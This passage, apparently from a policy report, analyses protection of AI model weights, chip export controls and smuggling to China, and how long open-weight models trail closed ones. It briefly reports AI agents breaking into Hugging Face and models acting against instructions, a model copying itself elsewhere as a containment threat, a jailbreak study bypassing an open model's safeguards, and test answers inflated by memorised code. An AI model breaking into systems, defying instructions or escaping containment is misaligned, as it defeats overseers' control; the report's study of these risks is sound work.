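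Anthropic names ten controls, including limits on outbound data, approval by two people and lists of permitted programs. It has blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which. This hides the gaps from attackers, but readers also can't tell which controls fully work.

Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as a person who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Some critics think this could cover many employees of the cloud companies that host Claude, though others dispute that reading. Developers also have to count AI models as possible insiders, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic's models have also acted against instructions in the real world (Fortune, 2026).

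Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. It also points out that blocking other ways to obtain a model's capabilities makes theft more attractive. If Anthropic stops distillation, for example, a Chinese developer that can no longer copy Claude's answers has a stronger reason to steal the weights. Progress on the second view's priorities could therefore increase the need for weight security, which the first view prioritises.

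Anthropic's scaling policy, revised in February 2026, recommends SL4 for the industry. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants every developer to be required to do, and that it doesn't commit Anthropic to following its own recommendation.

Much of what is public about OpenAI's defences comes from unnamed staff. They told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the company kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection, used fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked all internet connections without specific approval, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of the report. These measures are sensible, and several appear in the SL5 draft. But they can't be translated into a security level without knowing how many systems they cover and how many exceptions OpenAI allows.

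Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions recommend levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, with SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which level Google has reached, and the December reports don't cover the company, so its position is less clear than that of the other two developers.

Outside researchers mostly have to grade these policies instead of the defences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Part of the study covers containment, meaning security that prevents a model from being stolen or from copying itself elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should specify a measurable level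 of containment that is required once a model reaches a certain level of danger. They found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which nobody can measure. A company could instead make a promise that an auditor could at least try to disprove, such as that a class OC4 team starting with an engineer's account would have less than a 10 per cent chance of removing the weights.

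These scores depend on what companies have written down, so a company with excellent security but a vague policy would score badly. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B-, C+ and C respectively.

### Standards in preparation

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST Special Publication 800-239, could become the basis for an official American standard, though private companies would not have to follow it. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026. It names model theft as a major threat and divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It suggests that some high-security data centres could limit how fast data enters and leaves. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power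 and cooling, staff and supply chain to a separate project. A spy could exploit any of these, so a company that followed the final version fully would still have to show that it could keep out a state.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding a supplement for AI training to NIST's existing catalogue of controls. It also wants a shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft and sabotaged training runs. Without one, a developer might describe a stolen checkpoint as a storage fault, and nobody could compare its record with a competitor's.

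Several groups are working on these problems at once. The programme of NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 draft and a separate framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the groups agree on definitions, an auditor could eventually issue a certificate that means the same thing at every company. Otherwise, each developer may choose the standard it finds easiest to meet.

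### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect those models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which asks them to specify the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include insiders and attackers who don't work for a state, along with any others the developer expects. A developer could therefore sign the code without clearly promising to stop a foreign intelligence service. But it would have to report a serious breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it.

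California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework openly excludes attacks by states, a state could steal the weights without the developer having violated its framework. The law requires developers to report a weight theft only if it results in death or injury, so they wouldn't have to report an ordinary espionage operation in which a state copies a model and quietly studies it.

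Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that disclosure rules alone won't keep a state out, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months. He's right that publishing a plan doesn't stop an intruder, but disclosure can still help if it includes test results that customers, insurers or governments can act on. Thiergart has suggested giving developers cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules if they reach a certain security level, which would require the government to have a reliable way to check that level.

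### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would be to build a data centre that meets SL5 and let a government attack it. Thiergart proposed in 2025 that American intelligence agencies should help test such efforts, and few other organisations have comparable staff and methods. The agencies could start from several positions inside, such as an engineer's account, a program running in a weight enclave, or a chip on a laboratory bench. Each test would cost far less than a complete operation. The government could publish the attacker class, the starting position and whether any weights left the building, without revealing how its team got in.

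Better detection would also make a year without an alarm stronger evidence that no theft had occurred. Developers could store decoy files that look like model weights and that no legitimate program opens, so that any attempt to read one would raise an alarm. Intelligence agencies could tell a developer if they found signs of its model in a foreign laboratory. If such measures raised the chance of noticing a theft from 20 to 90 per cent, a year without an alarm would reduce the estimate in the earlier example to 9 per cent instead of 44.

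If government teams kept removing weights from a data centre that had every control in place, the sceptics would be right, at least about present technology. If the teams failed from every starting position for several years, while detection was good, the case for spending heavily on weight security would be much stronger. The teams would need to attack a training cluster as well as a site that only runs finished models, which is much easier to protect.

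## Do chip controls keep chips from barred users?

A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. Critics of the American export rules say Chinese companies get the best chips anyway, while supporters say those companies are badly short of them. Both sides can quote impressive numbers because a Chinese company can get computing power in four ways: buying smuggled chips, buying foreign chips legally, renting chips abroad, or buying chips made in China. Only smuggling always breaks American law, so counting all four as leaks makes enforcement look much worse than it is.

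### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of smuggling into China. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch calculates H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's, so one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit.

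The best-known earlier estimate, from CNAS (2025), was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Epoch compares the estimates like this, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
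| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

For 2024, Epoch's chip count is only about a quarter higher than CNAS's. Most of the difference between CNAS's 140,000 and Epoch's 660,000 arises because Epoch's figure covers a second year and uses a different unit.

Epoch made its estimate from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and then adjusted the total:

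smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists find about 25 per cent of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents reached China and they were 25 per cent of all those smuggled, the total would be 520,000. It would be about 160,000 if they were 80 per cent, and 1.3 million if they were 10 per cent.

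Almost 90 per cent of the allegedly smuggled chips come from two cases, involving the American server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Multiplying by four therefore assumes that smugglers have run several other operations of similar size unnoticed. Very large operations are probably easier to notice than small ones, so the multiplier may be too high.

Epoch also made an estimate from the Chinese end, multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median was 700,000 H100 equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the export end. The agreement between the two estimates is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence. CNAS had earlier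 found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Customs records provide a better check because they don't require anyone to guess a detection rate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Some of those servers may have been ordinary ones, but the estimate also leaves out any chips that came through other countries.

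### Nvidia's "insignificant diversion"

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* (2025) disagreed, noting that people smuggle cars. By October 2026, a company spokesperson was referring to "insignificant diversion" (Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*). On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026)).

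Epoch's median estimate is that diverted chips provide about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Chinese developers could therefore depend heavily on these chips even if they were so small a share of Nvidia's output that their diversion hardly showed in its accounts.

Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are less useful than legal ones. Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025) reports that the company called data centres built from them a "losing proposition" because they lack service and support. This is a fair reason to discount the estimates somewhat. But Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, and buyers are unlikely to pay that for machines they can't keep running. The controls cause this higher price, which means a developer with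 a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many chips.

### What prosecutors have proved

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. In the usual pattern, a company that looks legitimate orders the chips, ships them to South-East Asia and has someone repack them for China. In Tampa, prosecutors say the buyer was Janford Realtor, an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In Houston, they say warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The paperwork in a Los Angeles case listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exporters didn't need a licence for either at the time.

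The cases vary widely in size. The Tampa case involves about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, while the plea deal in the Houston case covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a front company bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent most of them to China, but Epoch found that the indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth there. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, which would be about 600 chips at the usual eight per server.

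Guilty pleas have established that people smuggle chips in this way, but not that they smuggled billions of dollars' worth. In the Super Micro case, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to testify if asked. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the former head of its Taiwan office is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In one of the five American cases, a judge has excluded key evidence.

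The allegations also show how smugglers may deceive inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House committee cited an earlier press investigation, from December 2024, that found smugglers copying serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China.

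CSET's favourable assessment of physical inspections therefore holds only if inspectors do more than read labels. They could switch on a random sample of servers and have each chip sign a number with its built-in key, as it would for a location check. A dummy couldn't produce a valid signature, and a relabelled chip's signature wouldn't match its label.

### Megaspeed and renting abroad

Megaspeed is an example of how a lawful buyer can serve a barred user. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or at a site nobody checked, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none of them.

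Nvidia's statements leave it unclear where the chips are. Huang once said the company had counted every chip, but it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to Mint. He told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but had stopped selling to it after some inspections were blocked, as reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating but hasn't charged it.

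Even if all 50,000 chips were found in Malaysia, Chinese developers might still have been using them. Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell such chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, a requirement the Commerce Department restated in guidance that Quartz (2026) reported in May. But Alibaba could legally rent the chips until the November rule, and a location check would have found nothing wrong.

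The new rule on remote access closes most of this channel if data centres identify their customers honestly. Commerce has also said it may blacklist companies or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia has promised to tell its data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed or six other newly blacklisted firms, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba says its unit never diverted restricted chips.

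The case also suggests that enforcement is slow. According to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, American officials began their inquiry in 2024 and requested Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, but Commerce didn't blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so American officials have to stop them before they arrive. In January 2026, members of Congress were trying to increase BIS's budget (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). BIS must now also process licences for five more countries and check who uses rented chips worldwide, so without more staff it could become even slower.

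### Licensed sales

The US government approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. The buyers included Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). The chips were Nvidia H200s and AMD's equivalent, each at least as fast as an H100. If sellers had delivered all of them, China would have gained more computing power from them than Epoch thinks it got from two years of smuggling.

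Very few H200 chips have been exported to China. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the published records mark several of the largest orders as "not shipped". Nobody has published the exact number delivered.

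These approvals may be unwise, but they are policy decisions rather than failures of enforcement. President Trump decided to allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*), and the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing policy in January. Someone who thinks the sales will benefit the Chinese military would need to get the policy changed, because more inspectors wouldn't stop approved shipments.

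The applications also give a rough idea of how many chips the controls keep out. Sellers applied to ship 3.4 million chips in six months, while Epoch estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 in two years. Sellers may have applied to ship more than they expected to sell, and China's government restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier American rules. But even if real demand was only a third of the amount in the applications, smuggling has replaced only a small part of the lost legal trade.

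### How much each channel supplies

Chinese factories are the hardest source to measure. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria puts the total computing power of Chinese-designed chips at about one million H100 equivalents. Chinese production is still small compared with Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, they would provide about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Epoch expects the figure to be less than 4 per cent in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

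The number of chips imported legally can greatly overstate the computing power they provide. Epoch AI estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, but most were weakened models such as the H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch estimates that all the H20s imported before April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for them, were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

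These figures give a rough division of the computing power available to Chinese companies:

| Channel | H100 equivalents | Share of total | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 23% (12–42%) | How much smuggling nobody detects |
| Legal imports | At least 220,000 | 8% (6–9%) | Leaves out older chips and the few H200s |
| Rented abroad | Up to 1 million | 35% (26–40%) | How much Chinese companies actually rent |
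| Made in China | About 1 million | 35% (26–40%) | Production and quality of Chinese chips |

The ranges for the shares reflect only the uncertainty about smuggling, so the true ranges are wider. The smuggling figure is for the end of 2025, while the figures for renting and Chinese production are from late 2026. If Chinese companies rent only half of what Zakaria thinks they can, renting falls to 21 per cent of the total and smuggling rises to 28. Still, most of China's computing power probably comes from channels that better policing of smugglers wouldn't affect.

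### Which measure closes which channel

| Measure | What it would reduce | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks (Chip Security Act) | Smuggling | Licensed sales, renting, Chinese chips |
| More BIS inspectors | Smuggling, and renting through front companies | Licensed sales, Chinese chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Licensed sales of Blackwell-class chips, some renting | Smuggling, Chinese chips and apparently H200 sales, unless Congress blocks them |
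| November rule on remote access | Large-scale renting, smuggling through five countries | Small-scale renting, smuggling through other countries, Chinese chips |
| Match Act | Growth of Chinese production | Chips China can already make, and the other three channels |
| Operating licences built into chips | Smuggling of new chips | Older chips, Chinese chips, and renting unless the issuer checks who the users are |

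Closing one channel can push buyers into another. After the United States restricted H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch. Chinese companies that lose their rented chips under the November rule may now pay more for smuggled ones. This is a good reason to introduce location checks at about the same time as limits on renting.

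### What data would settle the dispute

Huang has agreed to give the Senate committee a full account of Nvidia's sales and shipments to Singapore, Thailand and other South-East Asian markets, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says computers with its chips are being smuggled*. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which officials could compare with Nvidia's figures. A large gap would show inspectors where to look, though it wouldn't prove smuggling.

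A random sample would be even more useful. BIS could pick 1,000 chips at random from Nvidia's export records and ask each owner to produce the chip and have it sign a number. If 100 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between 8 and 12 per cent. Chips tend to disappear in batches, so the sample would have to cover many buyers, and the margin of error would be somewhat larger. Some missing chips would have broken or been legally resold. But the result would include smuggling that no journalist or prosecutor had noticed, which Epoch currently has to guess.

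The Commerce Department could publish deliveries of licensed chips as well as approvals. For rented computing power, it could use the customer records that exporters now have to obtain to publish the total used by Chinese-owned companies, without naming them. Chinese chip production will stay uncertain for longer, because no American agency can demand Huawei's factory records. Researchers have to estimate it from Huawei's purchases of memory chips and from its data centres, such as the one in Inner Mongolia that Epoch estimates has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

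## How long can exclusion delay others?

A developer that never loses a file still can't stop a rival with chips and good engineers from building a similar model. Against such rivals, even perfect security only buys time. People who would prepare for wide access expect it to buy a few months, while the case for guarding weights and chips is much stronger if it buys years. The time gained by preventing a theft is

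time gained = date the thief would have had an equally good model anyway − date of the theft

Someone who fails to steal a company's model might still build or download one that is as good. Once anyone can download such a model, there is little point in stealing the company's copy. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones therefore limits how long a company's security can hold back people who only want to run a model.

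### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests, or benchmarks. For each day, it measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

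The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of those samples. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. A third method converts the average gap in scores, 8 points, into time. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about seven months of progress. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers smooth trends of this kind because new models arrive in jumps, so comparing a model with the nearest one above or below it distorts the lag.

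*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

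The latest estimate for a Chinese model, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. On general ability, Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

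### Why scores can mislead about danger

An average score can rise steadily while a particular dangerous ability appears suddenly. In July, AISI cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump in hacking skills made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On another test, GLM-5.3 completed 4 per cent of a set of tasks of which GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, had completed none.

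Some of that success may come from remembering code seen in training. Irregular, a red-teaming company, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately added to open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so it inflates the scores of both groups without necessarily changing the lag. Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's success, because the model also helped Anthropic's researchers find previously unknown flaws.

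Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so a lag measured from public releases leaves out any time when only the company's own staff had the model.

For misuse, though, the effective lag may be shorter than the scores suggest, because a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that does. Providers of closed models can refuse requests and close accounts, which makes it hard for criminals to use the models' full capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests,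 using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching them, so a model with a high score might not be able to break into a well-run bank. AISI also warns against applying its results to other abilities, so the lag of four to seven months may not hold in biology.

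### How fast training gets cheaper

A rival with fewer chips can wait until it needs fewer. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then

years to wait = ln(reduction needed) ÷ ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Estimates of *g* range from about 3 to 60.

| *g* | Basis of the estimate | Wait for a tenfold reduction | Wait for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
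| 3 | How well models predict text, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Benchmark scores | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Later models catching up with earlier ones, low estimate | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 | Later models catching up with earlier ones, high estimate | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited the lowest rate, a halving every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho, Denain and colleagues in December 2025, estimated a rate of about 6. The range of 16 to 60 comes from a quick analysis that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the same month.

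These estimates measure different things. Text prediction mostly captures improvements in the main stage of training and misses those in the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools. Benchmark scores reflect both. MIRI's team looked at how cheaply a later model could reach a level that an earlier one had reached. A developer that follows knows the level is possible, can use methods published since, and may train on a stronger model's answers without paying for that model's training. It may also tune its model for the tests.

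In Epoch's data, the estimated fall in the compute needed to reach a given score depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell nearly threefold a year. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with an estimated 86 times less compute. However, Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed to.

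The right rate for predicting a delay depends on how much the follower can learn from its rivals. A company that can read rivals' papers and collect their models' answers may catch up at roughly MIRI's rates. One that has to discover everything for itself would probably be closer to the lower rates. For a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, the table gives a delay of seven months at the highest rate and about two years at the lowest. Keeping research and model outputs from rivals could therefore add many months to the delay that chip controls cause, if companies could manage it.

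### Training across many small sites

Agreements that limit chips also become less effective as developing advanced AI takes less compute. Under MIRI's draft agreement, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. A covert project might spread 1,000 H100s over 63 undeclared sites and link them over the internet.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that greatly reduces how much data the sites must exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Later methods also compress the changes. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, a full update is 144 gigabytes and would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. Compressing it a hundredfold would cut that to about two minutes.

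One of the largest publicly reported models trained by participants over the internet is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Its developers reported in March 2026 that it performed about as well as conventionally trained models with similar computing budgets. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations. This is about half the threshold above which MIRI's proposal would ban new training, and about a fortieth of what GPT-4 needed.

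On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s in one place could repeat GPT-4's training in eight months. The 63 sites would need ten months if they lost a fifth of their time to slow connections. If *g* is 6, a project that started a year later could reach the same ability in less than two months. Each site would also be hard to find.

Memory is a more serious obstacle. With common methods, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough for at most 80 billion weights, whereas GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion. A project could split a larger model between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange data constantly. It could also move some data to slower memory, but training would take longer. Running 63 sites also takes more people than running one, and any of them might reveal the project. A developer could therefore plausibly use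 small sites to build something like GPT-4 in secret, but would struggle to match the leading developers that way.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because the model makes many separate attempts at a task and different sites can run different attempts. Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way in 2025. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, largely by reinforcement learning. If that's right, someone who downloads or steals a strong base model could improve it a lot without one large data centre, though they would still need skilled engineers and good training tasks.

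### What a stolen copy is worth

At 4 bits per weight, a stolen model the size of GLM-5.3 would take up about 350 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight H100s. That server would cost about $250,000 at MIRI's 2025 prices. AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 against its simulated network cost $46. But a thief who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need a data centre.

A stolen model's advantage also shrinks as the thief's own models improve. If the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index and the thief's own models stay 8 points behind, a model stolen on the day of its release stays ahead of them for about seven months. Training the stolen model further could extend this period.

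A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to the thief. How much more depends on how much of the research consists of waiting for chips to finish experiments, which a cleverer model can't shorten unless it also designs better experiments:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

Here *w* is the share of research time spent waiting for chips, and *s* is how many times faster the model makes the rest of the work. The table uses an invented *s* of 5 and shows how much extra research the thief could do in the seven months before the copy falls behind.

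| Research time spent waiting for chips | Overall speed-up | Extra research in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 28 months' worth |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 12 months' worth |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 5 months' worth |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1 month's worth |

A thief with plenty of chips could gain more than two years of research by stealing a model's weights, while one who is very short of chips would gain about a month. Chip controls therefore make stolen weights less valuable, which is a reason to fund both chip controls and weight security.

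Faster research also puts more progress into each month of lag. If the leading company's research runs three times as fast as before, a rival seven months behind is missing 21 months of progress at the old pace. The company's security would then protect much more than it does now, even though the delay would still be seven months.

### Small groups, companies and states

A small violent group that can't steal a leading model has to wait for someone to publish one. At present it would wait four to seven months for an open model with comparable hacking skills. It might wait longer for one it could run at home, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. If every developer stopped publishing dangerous models, the group would have to wait until it could afford to train its own. At the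 rates above, the cost of training a model would take between 1.1 and 4.2 years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. The longer waits are more plausible, because the group would have few experts and perhaps no stronger model to copy from. Exclusion could therefore delay small groups by years, but only if it covers open models, which would require Chinese developers to agree.

An experienced company can do much better. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet the model came out less than six months later and scored only 2 points lower. At a *g* of 3, matching GPT-5 with so little compute should have taken more than two years. Epoch's compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have benefited from the distillation that Anthropic alleges. Still, companies like Moonshot are catching up at close to MIRI's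 faster rates, which suggests the measures in force before November 2026 have kept them months behind rather than years.

A leading state could go further by pooling its companies' chips and staff. On MIRI's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take about a week to do the computation that Epoch thinks GPT-5 needed, and Chinese companies probably have access to the equivalent of well over two million. China therefore has enough chips for a single large training run, although a shortage would still limit how many experiments and copies of the model its researchers could run. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, perfect weight security at American companies would keep an equally good model from the Chinese state for roughly that long. Only an agreement that China observed could plausibly hold it back for many years.

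### What would settle the question

AISI and CAISI could test every leading model, including those that companies use only internally, on the same unpublished tasks. For each dangerous ability, they would record when a closed model first had it and when an open model did. This would give separate lags for hacking, biology and AI research instead of one average, and would count the months before a model's public release. Developers would have to let the institutes test unreleased models, and the institutes would need to keep writing new tasks so that models couldn't pass by using memorised answers.

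An experiment could also narrow the range for *g*. Two teams would get the same budget and try to match an older model, but only one could train on a stronger model's answers. The difference in the compute they needed would show how much followers depend on distillation. In a similar experiment, two research teams would get the same limited number of chips, but only one would get a leading model. This would show how much a thief with few chips would gain from stealing such a model.

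The American rule on rented computing power, in force since 19 November, offers a test of whether restricting chips can delay experienced companies. If Chinese models were 18 months behind by the end of 2028, that would be strong evidence that it can, because the lag has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. If the lag were still about seven months and Chinese companies had lost most of their rented chips, the case for spending more on chip controls would be much weaker. A lag of ten months would be weak evidence either way, because the lag varied by more than three months before the rule existed.

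## Where money and effort should go first

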